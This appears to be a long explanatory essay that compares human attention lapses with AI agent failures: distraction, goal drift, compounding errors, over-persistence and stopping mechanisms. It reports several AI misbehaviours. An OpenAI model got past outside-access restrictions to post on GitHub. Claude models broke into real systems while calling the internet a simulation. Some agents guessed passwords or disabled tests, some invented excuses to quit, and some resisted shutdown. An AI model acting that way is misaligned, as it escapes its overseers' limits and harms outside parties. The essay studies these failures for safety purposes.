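*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) offers a way to generate lapses from an underlying cause. It models someone driving along a straight, empty road while doing something like texting. The model uses active inference, a theory in which people choose actions they expect to bring about what they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. The simulated driver prefers to keep up speed and stay near the middle of a 3-metre-wide lane, but also prefers to look away, which represents the wish to text. While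 looking away, the driver receives no information about the road, so uncertainty about the car's position grows until looking back is worth more than continuing to text.

In an invented example, a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of that lane, with 0.6 metres to spare on each side. Its possible sideways position follows a normal curve whose standard deviation grows by 0.2 metres for every second the driver doesn't look at the road. The chance that the car is over a line is then 0.3% after one second, 13% after two and 32% after three. In a lane 4 metres wide, the chance would be only 0.6% after two seconds, so the driver could text for longer. A rule that made drivers look away at random for a fixed share of the time would leave out this adjustment.

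The researchers compared summary statistics from ten simulated runs with data from human drivers. This can test whether typical glances are realistic, but ten runs provide little evidence about unusually long glances, which may matter most for safety. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reviews evidence that looking away from the road for more than about two seconds raises the risk of a crash, though studies differ on the threshold. The model also leaves out peripheral vision. Its driver looks away for a reason, so it would need a different mechanism to simulate a driver who daydreams with her eyes on the road. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), by researchers from Waymo and Delft University of Technology, applies the same theory to how drivers avoid collisions.

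### The human driver a machine has to match

A realistic model of a human driver can be a poor standard for judging a machine, because a machine with human lapses could meet it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, instead compares its system with a model driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo puts its system in situations where another road user creates the danger, then compares the system's collisions, and the injuries they would cause, with NIEON's.

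NIEON's response times come from people who had their eyes on the road when the conflict arose. The model fits a straight line,

response time = A + B × ramp-up time

where the ramp-up time reflects how gradually the danger becomes apparent. A car that swerves suddenly gets a faster response than one that drifts. Lowering A makes the standard stricter, much like choosing a quicker group of people. NIEON still takes time to respond, but it is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. No real driver meets that description on every trip.

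UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, refers to a "competent and careful" human driver. In one of its models, such a driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in dangerously and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. These delays assume an attentive driver and include no extra time for looking away. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, links being "careful" to perceiving a risk in time.

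The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act does not specify how quickly such drivers respond or where they look. Careful driving surely allows a quick look at a mirror and rules out texting, but it is unclear whether it allows an occasional daydream. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. That comparison includes inattention, because some drivers on those roads are distracted. A vehicle slightly safer than average traffic could therefore help with the second aim and still fall short of the first.

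The same choice arises in setting a standard for an agent that monitors a cockpit. An agent that missed one callout in five would match the experienced pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulator, but it would fall short of the procedure those pilots were trying to follow, which requires every callout.

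## Do today's AI agents wander from their tasks?

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. While staff were recording a coding demonstration, Claude stopped coding and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* mentions this in one sentence, as one of several "amusing errors", and gives no cause.

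One instance of Claude leaving a task doesn't show that it was bored, even if it looks that way. Evidence of boredom would be Claude leaving more often when the work was duller, but Anthropic reported no such comparison. A misclick is a simpler possible explanation. Claude chose where to click by counting pixels on a screenshot, and in another session it accidentally clicked to stop the screen recording. A similar slip could have opened a page of photos, and Claude might then have kept browsing because it picks its next action from what is on the screen. It also made many other mistakes, scoring 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer use on which people generally score 70–75%.

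Researchers have since studied agents over many more runs. Agents sometimes leave their tasks or lose track of their goals, but the causes researchers have identified have little to do with dull work.

### Old notes in the code

*Agent Distraction* (Saccone and Garikapati, 2026) measured how often coding agents at Google took detours, using the TODO comments in code. Programmers often leave these comments with the number of a bug that somebody should fix, and a comment can stay there for years after the bug is gone. The study compared each bug number an agent came across with the bug's current status and with what the developer had asked for.

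In 13% of the millions of sessions in which agents read files, the agent came across a comment that mentioned a bug. Agents followed up on the comment in 6% of these encounters and ignored it in the rest. In 83% of the sessions with a follow-up, the developer had not asked about the bug. Of these unprompted detours, 41% led to bugs that were already closed and 57% to open bugs outside the request. For the open bugs, agents usually just looked up the details, but they edited code 39% of the time.

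Multiplying these percentages would not give the share of sessions with a detour, because some are shares of sessions and others are shares of encounters. Suppose 100 exposed sessions contain ten encounters each. Agents would follow up on 60 of the 1,000 encounters, but those 60 could fall in 60 different sessions or in only six.

Sessions with an unprompted detour took 70% more steps, used 77% more tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) and kept the developer waiting 105% longer. Saccone and Garikapati estimated these differences by regression, a statistical method that let them compare sessions while adjusting for the developer, the type of task, the complexity of the code, the class of model, the number of files read, the length of the request and the step at which the comment appeared.

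The regression can't adjust for unrecorded factors. An unusually confusing problem might make an agent look up old bugs and also take longer for other reasons. A session that runs long for any reason also gives the agent more chances to take a detour. Both would make detours seem to lengthen sessions more than they do. The adjustment for files read could have the opposite effect, because detours often involve reading extra files, and comparing sessions with equal numbers of files leaves out some of the time this adds.

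Saccone and Garikapati write that agents see a call to action in notes that people easily skim past. However, their agents also ignored most of the notes, and the researchers did not measure how often people follow one up. Distraction was rare, but it adds up over millions of sessions. To reduce it, Google used other agents to find obsolete comments and propose deleting them, and human reviewers accepted more than 95% of the proposals.

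Google's method could only find detours that began with something the agent had read. Similarly, a pilot might be distracted by a maintenance reminder about a fault that engineers fixed last month. But a pilot can also start daydreaming with nothing in view to prompt it, and the method could not detect an agent doing the equivalent.

### Goals that give way

An agent can also keep doing the right work but gradually stop serving the right goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike and colleagues put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no shares served both goals. Every quarter the agent received new prices and traded. It also received news and emails that favoured the other goal, such as a pension fund's complaint about poor returns, but no direct order to change.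 If it switched goals, it received messages praising the new strategy.

The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no pressure. If an agent put 80% of its money into the right shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. When the instructions only told agents to maximise profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, drifted most. Most of the drift disappeared when the instructions added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions.

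A harder test required agents to pursue profit for a set number of quarters, then notice that the fund had reached a target and switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the first phase lasted 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, except that it occasionally failed to sell some of the old shares.

One possible cause was that the instructions were too far back in the text. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the first phase with filler of the same length, and drift mostly shrank. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift grew with the number of these replies. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations they based this on were not statistically significant.

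Menon and colleagues gave the fund to newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models hardly drifted under the same kind of pressure for 30 quarters. They then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted for 30 quarters, with that agent's record still in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a long phase with a different goal.

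Inheriting another agent's record did less harm in a second simulation, where agents ordered the queue in an emergency room. They were told to put insured patients first but were pressured to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Many people would prefer an agent that drifted here, so a drift score measures whether an agent follows its instructions, not whether those instructions are good.

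A record can also keep an agent pursuing an outdated goal. In another test, agents pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the original instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasoned first usually switched.

An AI agent that takes over a task partway through might treat the log of earlier work as an example of how to do the job, even if that work contains mistakes. A human can question them, as a relief pilot could on finding that the previous crew had been cutting into the fuel reserve.

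### Small errors over many steps

An agent can fail a long task without any distraction or drift, simply because it has many chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of getting through t steps is

p^t

If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that small gains in reliability allow much longer tasks. An agent has even odds of completing about 69 steps at 99% per step, and about 690 at 99.9%.

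The formula assumes that steps are independent, that p is constant and that the agent never corrects itself. Under these assumptions the hundredth step is as reliable as the first, so the falling success rate is not evidence of anything like fatigue.

Sinha and colleagues found that models become less reliable at individual steps as a task goes on. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell as the turns went on.

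To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. When every earlier answer was right, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes these models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model is trained to continue a text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

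Self-conditioning leads to more mistakes after the first one but, unlike compounding, doesn't lower the chance of a perfect run. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% afterward. Its chance of completing 100 steps perfectly is 37%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, but it makes about 2.5 mistakes on average instead of one. The extra mistakes matter most in jobs where people can recover from one slip but not from several in a row, which includes much of flying.

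Three studies from 2026 measured performance on longer tasks, mostly with models well behind the best available. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on following a hidden chain in which each link revealed the next. Seven always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were already old. The paper also projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, but its formula gives about 2%, so the projections are not usable.

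Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models through 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. Scores that gave credit for partly finished work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document jobs that take a person most of an hour need only four to eight actions from an agent, so the time a person needs can be a poor guide to how many chances the agent has to go wrong.

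Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working coherently. They looked for a sudden rise in the variety of tools the agent uses over five steps. This method could miss an agent that repeats one action endlessly, and it might flag an agent that responds to an alarm by checking many instruments, as a pilot would.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 in more than 3,100 runs. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and forgotten constraints became the main failures. A language model classified the causes of failure, and the researchers checked its judgments against people's on 40 runs.

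Newer models can complete much longer tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. That length grew from four seconds in 2019 to more than 16 hours in 2026, according to METR figures cited in *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026). Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the test set that METR (2026) introduced in January would take a person eight hours or more, so there is less evidence about the longest tasks.

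A 50% chance of success is also far too low for a role like a pilot's. If failures came at a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing 16 hours of work would have a 99% chance of success only on work lasting about 14 minutes or less.

### What changes in a long session

Most tests give an agent a fresh context for every task, but agents in use often keep their history. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents work through up to 40 tasks in one session and compared their results with those from doing the same tasks separately. On average, GPT-5.4 stayed within 0.3 percentage points of its success rate on separate tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 within 1.7, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. These models are much newer than most of those in the other long-task studies, though companies have since released stronger ones.

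All three models did less work per task, writing 20–60% fewer tokens and, on programming tasks, opening 24–32% fewer files. On the personal-assistant tasks, the drop began with the second task, long before the context was full. The agents were already familiar with the code, so doing less need not mean they were slacking, and for GPT-5.4 and Claude the shortcuts did little harm on average.

Shortcuts caused problems when agents did not check them. One agent wrote a script that fetched a user's contacts but stopped at 130, and it was reused in later tasks for the same user. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. The comparison is observational, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

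GPT-5.4 also became less consistent on the programming tasks. Its average success rate fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points, and people who rely on an agent would care more about the second drop.

In tests by Froger and colleagues, all three models did worse at programming when they could keep up to 900,000 tokens of history than when they had a smaller context window. With the large window, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower than on the same tasks done separately, Claude 7.1 points lower and DeepSeek 15.1 points lower. A very small window also hurt performance on the personal-assistant tasks, because the software kept replacing the history with summaries that lost information. Mittal also found that performance fell faster when agents could see less of their history, and concluded that the number of steps causes the decline, not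 the length of the context. Froger's results with the large window suggest that length matters too, at least over very long sessions.

Agents can also break down for reasons that seem unrelated to a full context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a simulation in which models ran a vending-machine business. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs, and they rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear relation to how full the context was.

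*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested a fresh start by resetting the software environment once during long data-analysis tasks. The reset helped on tasks where agents without a reset did badly and hurt on tasks where they did well. Luck could produce some of this pattern, because the paper grouped the tasks by those same results without a reset. An agent that did badly partly through bad luck would tend to do better on any second attempt.

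Training can reduce the losses. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on series of tasks that continued from a long history. On programming tasks, which this training did not include, its loss in long sessions shrank from 20.2 points to 6.0. Training on the same tasks one at a time left the loss at 21.9. The model trained on long sessions also tested its code 2.7 times per task, compared with about 1.1.

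### Agents with nothing to do

People often get bored when they have nothing to do, so some experimenters have left AI models idle. Kellogg, in *Does AI Get Bored?*, told models they had ten hours to use however they liked. The clock was simulated and advanced according to how much text the model wrote. The only reply the model received was the time remaining.

In an informal test, many models began repeating nearly the same message, and one kept drawing clock faces. In one conversation, GPT-5 invented a programming language and wrote a five-part story. These are anecdotes, and the conversations contained little except a countdown and the model's own replies. A model that copies patterns in its context would repeat itself in such a conversation whether or not it had anything like boredom.

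*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes a more formal setup, in which agents without a task built projects, studied their own behaviour or wrote about philosophical ideas. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) ran a much larger test with ten mostly older models. They gave agents the files of a fictional public service, such as a hospital planning its wards, and open-ended prompts like "Do what you want."

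In 80.3% of these runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it ran out of turns or time, though it was rarely inactive. Across all the runs, including those with a set task, agents spent 27.3% of their turns rereading files, even though the files changed only when the agent changed them. Prompting agents to look at the files and see what needed doing made little difference, whereas agents with an explicit task produced something 86% of the time.

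A pilot-like agent has a task even when nothing is happening, so these tests are weak evidence about how it would behave on a quiet flight. They are more relevant to an agent that has finished its work, or one whose only instruction is to keep watch.

### Watching for a rare event

A closer comparison with the human vigilance decrement would be an agent that watches for rare signals over a long period. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that the human decline has "no obvious analogue in a stateless next-token predictor". A stateless model keeps nothing from one step to the next except the text it receives, so given the same text, it is no more tired after ten hours than after one.

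In practice, an agent seldom receives the same text twice, because its record keeps growing. Suppose it has checked an engine 500 times and written "normal" each time. If agents copy their earlier behaviour, as Arike and colleagues suspect, it might become more likely to write "normal" again even when a faint sign of trouble appears. That would resemble the growing caution of human observers, but the agent would need a shorter or more varied record rather than the break that Mackworth's observers needed. None of these studies tested this possibility.

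Some researchers describe fatigue in language models. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) measures it partly by how much a model's internal attention to the original prompt declines as it writes a long text. The experiments covered only small models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Fatigue in this sense depends on the length of the text, so waiting for hours without adding text would not cause it.

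Maldaner and colleagues built one of the few tests in which agents mostly have to wait. It has 100 tasks on imitation websites, such as watching a share price and telling the user when it reaches $500. In 20 of them, the event the agent is watching for never happens, and it has to keep watching until the end. Agents built on three different models completed between 46% and 75% of the ten-minute tasks.

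The way an agent waited affected both its success rate and its cost. When the researchers stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, a GPT-5.4 agent that chose how long to sleep before checking again completed 56% of them. An agent with the same model completed 69% at about a tenth of the cost when it could name a condition and have a simpler program wake it once that condition was met. With this setup, the model didn't have to add hundreds of uneventful checks to its record.

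These results don't show whether agents miss more events as a watch goes on. The events came at random times between 10 seconds and 10 minutes into the standard tasks, so researchers could compare early events with late ones. But 10 minutes is short compared with the half hour it took Mackworth's observers to show a clear decline.

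## Can an agent be too persistent?

In several of the most serious agent failures of 2026, the agents did harm by staying on task for hours when they should have stopped, asked or given up. This is called over-persistence. The crew of Flight 401 did something similar when they kept working on a faulty light. Artificial boredom might seem a natural remedy.

### Working past a restriction

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture, and some staff were using it for other work. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its permitted area.

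In one test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step. The model's persistence made it useful but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions.

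OpenAI paused access while it built new safeguards. It found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. A new monitor reviews the whole session and can pause it, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would approve.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the model forgot its restrictions. He thinks its goals overrode its instructions. If so, a better memory wouldn't fix the main problem. OpenAI's account partly supports him. It describes another case in which the model told its user that it was working around a safeguard, so it hadn't forgotten that one.

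### Explaining away the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning. It also found that they recklessly kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

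The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the results the model had received to separate copies of it, one at a time and without the history. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems, while the original model had clearly identified only 1% as real during the incident. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas the original model often hadn't commented on whether a result was real. But it had explicitly treated 72% of the results as part of a simulation, so missing comments explain only part of the gap.

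Anthropic then replayed moments shortly before harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one more turn since, and 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The reminder was still in the model's context after three turns, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the decline. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's ongoing activity outweighs the instruction.

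In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

### Restating the new task and doing the old one

Agents can also continue with the wrong thing in ordinary work. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced the task description with "xxxx", left everything else in place, and told the agents they could ask for clarification.

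GPT-5.6-Sol took another action anyway in 81% of its responses in the household simulation and 95% in the shop, but only 37% in the science simulation. In the household simulation, it acted 99.7% of the time when the recent steps suggested an obvious next one, such as opening a cupboard it had just walked up to with an object in hand, but 29% of the time when no next step was obvious.

Some of these actions would make sense whatever the task was, but others would not. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in the shop, and in 920 of them it acknowledged that it didn't know what the user wanted. A language model reviewed those 920 and judged that all of them depended on the missing information.

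Liu and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible. Suppose a recorded demonstration shows somebody carrying a book to a shelf and putting it there. A model can predict the last step by checking the task, or by relying on the pattern that people who carry books to shelves usually put them there. Both methods fit the recording equally well, so training on it doesn't favor checking the task.

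To test this, they trained smaller models on demonstrations, then swapped in a different task for which the recorded action was wrong. As training went on, most models repeated the recorded action more often. Training one model, Qwen3-8B, on demonstrations that restated the task before each action did not fix the problem. In one example, it correctly restated its new task of putting two phones in a safe, then repeated the recorded action and put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

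Aviation relies heavily on pilots reading instructions back to controllers, who can then catch any misunderstanding. An agent with this fault could read back a new altitude correctly and still continue to the old one, so a correct readback would be weak evidence that it would comply.

Liu and colleagues also tried a remedy. During training, they measured how poorly the model predicted each recorded response under its original task and under a similar but different one, and took the ratio

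ρ = L_different / L_original

where L is the prediction loss, which is higher when the model finds the response less likely. Suppose the losses are 1.2 and 0.6 at first, so ρ is 2. If they later fall to 0.30 and 0.25, ρ is only 1.2, and the model now expects the response almost as strongly when it is wrong for the task. The method penalises the model whenever ρ drops below its starting value. For Qwen3-8B, it raised average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from about 43% to 48%.

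### Locked into an early pattern

An agent can also hold on to an idea it formed early in a task. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) gave agents three games whose rules they had to discover by experiment. In one, the agent moved around a grid of letters, each with a hidden effect on its score. Landing on an A, for instance, added 2 points if the number of steps so far was divisible by three and subtracted 1 point otherwise. An agent that landed on an A at steps 6 and 12 might conclude that A is always worth 2 points and never test the idea again.

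Luo and colleagues read through records of the games and concluded that many failures came from what they call in-context locking, in which agents settled on early assumptions or habits and then tried only a narrow range of familiar actions. As further evidence, they measured how uncertain one model, GLM-4.5, was about each next word it wrote. This uncertainty fell as the games went on and rose again only near the end. Locking could explain the fall, but so could the model learning the rules or repeating the same format, so the game records are better evidence of locking.

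More time did not reliably help. In the grid game, GLM-4.5's average score peaked at 7.3 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. It did better when Luo and colleagues cleared its history as the context filled up and had it continue from its own notes. Shortening the history may also have helped Mythos 5. Late in its run, it had almost stopped admitting that its actions might affect real systems, but it admitted this in about 40% of answers after the software shortened its history for the second time. The first shortening had no such effect. Clearing or shortening an agent's history may therefore weaken an early assumption, unless the agent has copied it into its notes.

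### The case for an urge to give up

The best argument for a general urge to give up is that it could work in situations nobody foresaw, such as the mistakes in Anthropic's test environments. An agent that lost interest in a task as its efforts stopped producing results would not need a list of conditions for stopping.

Coding agents could stop sooner. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models programming tasks and then broke something in the environment, for example by making the files impossible to edit. When only outside help could fix the problem, agents had seen enough to know this after 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34% of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. In about 4% of runs, an agent tried something unsafe, such as guessing a password or disabling a test.

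The agent usually had enough evidence to stop within the first tenth of the available steps, so it is not very surprising that every unsafe attempt came after it had that evidence. Still, an agent that lost interest after ten fruitless steps would have avoided many of these attempts. Giving up would also have done little damage, since the broken program would have stayed as it was.

Quitting can also save computation. In *BAGEN* (2026), ending a run whenever the model predicted that it would fail cut the tokens used on failed runs by 28% to 64%, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

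### Why boredom would not have prevented the incidents

Boredom with a method is different from giving up a goal, and the difference mattered in Anthropic's incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its assigned target for about 1,800 actions without success. Then it searched more widely, found a real company with almost the same name, and attacked that instead. An agent that bored more easily might have left the assigned target and reached the real company sooner. Mythos 5 kept trying new approaches and getting new results, so a boredom signal based on novelty might not have triggered.

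An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised this, and used a command to end the task. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it, so a stronger urge to quit would not have made it work. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also carried on with the task and broke into an outside organisation's system.

Anthropic tested the value of an exit more directly with an internal research model whose target had shut down during its run. Researchers replayed the run and told the model that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays that began when the model found its target gone, it quit within four turns every time. In replays that began later, after it had started to debate whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. An exit seems to work best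 before the agent has found a way to continue.

A reward for quitting could also teach an agent to quit too readily, much as Metoyer's agents got relief from a reset and left their task undone. Anthropic saw hints of this in Mythos 5's training, where 19% of the episodes it flagged for biased reasoning involved an invented excuse to give up. The biased reasoning that let a model justify ignoring a warning could also let it justify abandoning hard work.

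### The long emergency

A general urge to give up would be most dangerous when a task looks hopeless but is necessary. Suppose an agent is flying an aircraft that loses an engine over an ocean, three hours from the nearest airport. The agent's attempts to restart the engine all fail, and for most of those three hours it learns nothing new. By most measures of progress it is stuck, but it has to keep the aircraft flying.

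The following invented example shows how hard it is to tune such an urge. If an agent has a 1% chance of giving up in each minute without progress, its chance of still flying after three hours is

0.99^180 ≈ 16%

To raise that to 99%, its designers would have to make the urge so weak that an agent stuck on a hopeless task would continue for about 12 days on average. They could switch the urge off in emergencies, but then they would have to define emergencies in advance, and a general urge was appealing because it didn't require that.

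A signal that takes more than time into account can still be wrong. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to predict from a coding agent's latest steps whether the run would fail. They set its threshold so that it should stop at most 5% of runs that would have succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna on one set of tasks, it stopped only 1% of such runs but caught only 5% of the failures. On another set, it stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded, yet still lowered the cost per solved task by 24%. That result might satisfy a software company, but an airline could not accept an agent that abandoned more than a quarter of the emergencies it could have survived.

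Agents sometimes quit too early even without an added urge to stop. When Luo and colleagues let agents decide when they had experimented enough, Qwen3-235B made about 25 tool calls in one game instead of 99, and its score fell by more than 6 points.

### Better ways to make an agent stop

**Effort limits** are simple and don't depend on the agent's judgment, but they apply regardless of what the agent is doing. The run with the early Opus 4.6 ended when the model used up its token budget, and the Mythos 5 run ended when the session timed out, but both agents had already done harm by then. A tighter limit would have helped, but it would also cut short tasks that take a long time. Some tasks can't stop when the limit is reached. For example, a flight can't end because the agent has used up its steps.

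**Explicit stopping conditions** work like the event triggers that helped bold agents in the Tileworld. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simply letting agents quit, testing 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and serious risks, such as giving somebody access to a smart lock. Telling agents only that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them when they had to quit, such as when they needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40, and average helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

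That small loss partly reflects the tasks, which Bonagiri and colleagues chose because going ahead was often a mistake. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of them. One of the conditions for quitting was that an agent could not rule out negative consequences for any of its possible actions. A pilot in an emergency can almost never rule them out, so an agent that followed this rule while flying a plane would quit just when it was needed. Quitting conditions for a role like a pilot's also have to account for the danger of stopping.

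**Asking for help** made a bigger difference for Chen and colleagues' coding agents. The agents could already end a task by reporting that they couldn't check their work. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, the share of blocked runs that reached the step limit fell from 34% to 6.7%. The share of runs with an unsafe attempt after the evidence was available fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The researchers added the tool and the instructions together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

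One drawback was that in ten runs, agents handed over with nothing done when the fault would have cleared if they had tried again. Nine of the ten involved GPT-5.6 Terra. Nearly all the agents' requests for help described the obstacle clearly, but 36% did not fully explain what the agent had already done or checked, which the person taking over needs to know.

Some models need more than a tool for asking for help. Qwen3-Coder-30B asked in only a fifth of the runs where it was blocked. On a separate set of tasks, a simple program raised that share from 16% to 43% by watching for telltale errors and prompting the model to review its options.

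Developers can also train a model to accept failure. Anthropic built training tasks with a legitimate obstacle, in which the model earned a reward only by accepting that it could not finish. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. The final version also had a penalty for asking unnecessary questions, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake and no longer believes they were a particular cause of laziness. Another version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning in simulated tests, on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

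**A stop command** is meant for cases in which the agent doesn't recognise that it should stop, but agents don't always obey it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes tests that insert a shutdown request while an agent is working. Some agents that didn't comply said they were putting the task first. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues found models resisted shutdown more often when the command was in the system prompt, even though these standing instructions rank above a user's messages.

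An agent may also have good reason to doubt a command. If it can't verify who sent a shutdown request, it may be refusing out of caution about the source. An agent in a cockpit, for example, should not obey messages from just anybody.

For these reasons, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. People should also be able to pause or redirect an agent without ending the job. Halting the program in an aircraft could leave nobody in control, so the stop command would first have to transfer control to a pilot or a simpler autopilot.

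## What happens when a focused controller meets unfamiliar conditions?

An agent can stay on task, stop when it should, and still fail because it meets something its training did not cover. A wandering mind might seem useful here, since it sometimes notices things it was not told to look for. Whether mind-wandering could make a machine more adaptable depends on what "adaptable" means.

### Three kinds of adaptability

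Reacting means handling a kind of event the agent met in training. A driverless car reacts when it brakes for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The car may never have encountered this pedestrian or this van, but it met similar situations in training.

A controller generalises if the same policy works well in conditions unlike those it was trained in. A drone that learned to fly in a green forest generalises if it can also find its way through a snowy one.

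An agent can also change its policy while it is operating, so that the same readings later lead to a different action. For example, an autopilot might detect that the elevator has lost half its effect and start moving it twice as far.

Wandering attention does not by itself enable an agent to react to unfamiliar conditions, generalise to them or learn from them. To react, an agent has to look at the right thing in time, and irregular checks detect events later on average than the same number of regular ones. Generalising depends on how the policy interprets the agent's observations. A car that can't tell a closed lane from an open one won't learn to by looking at a billboard, or even by looking at the cones more often. Changing the policy requires a learning rule. Exploration algorithms collect experience for such a rule to use, but a frozen policy has no learning rule.

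Wandering is most likely to help when a fault appears somewhere nobody thought to check. Suppose an aircraft has 500 minor readings outside the agent's usual scan. After 500 looks, an agent that picks one at random each time will have seen about 63% of them, because it sees some more than once, while an agent that goes through them in order will have seen them all. A designer worried about neglected readings can therefore schedule a sweep, though the agent must still recognise a bad reading when it finds one.

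### Waymo's record on city streets

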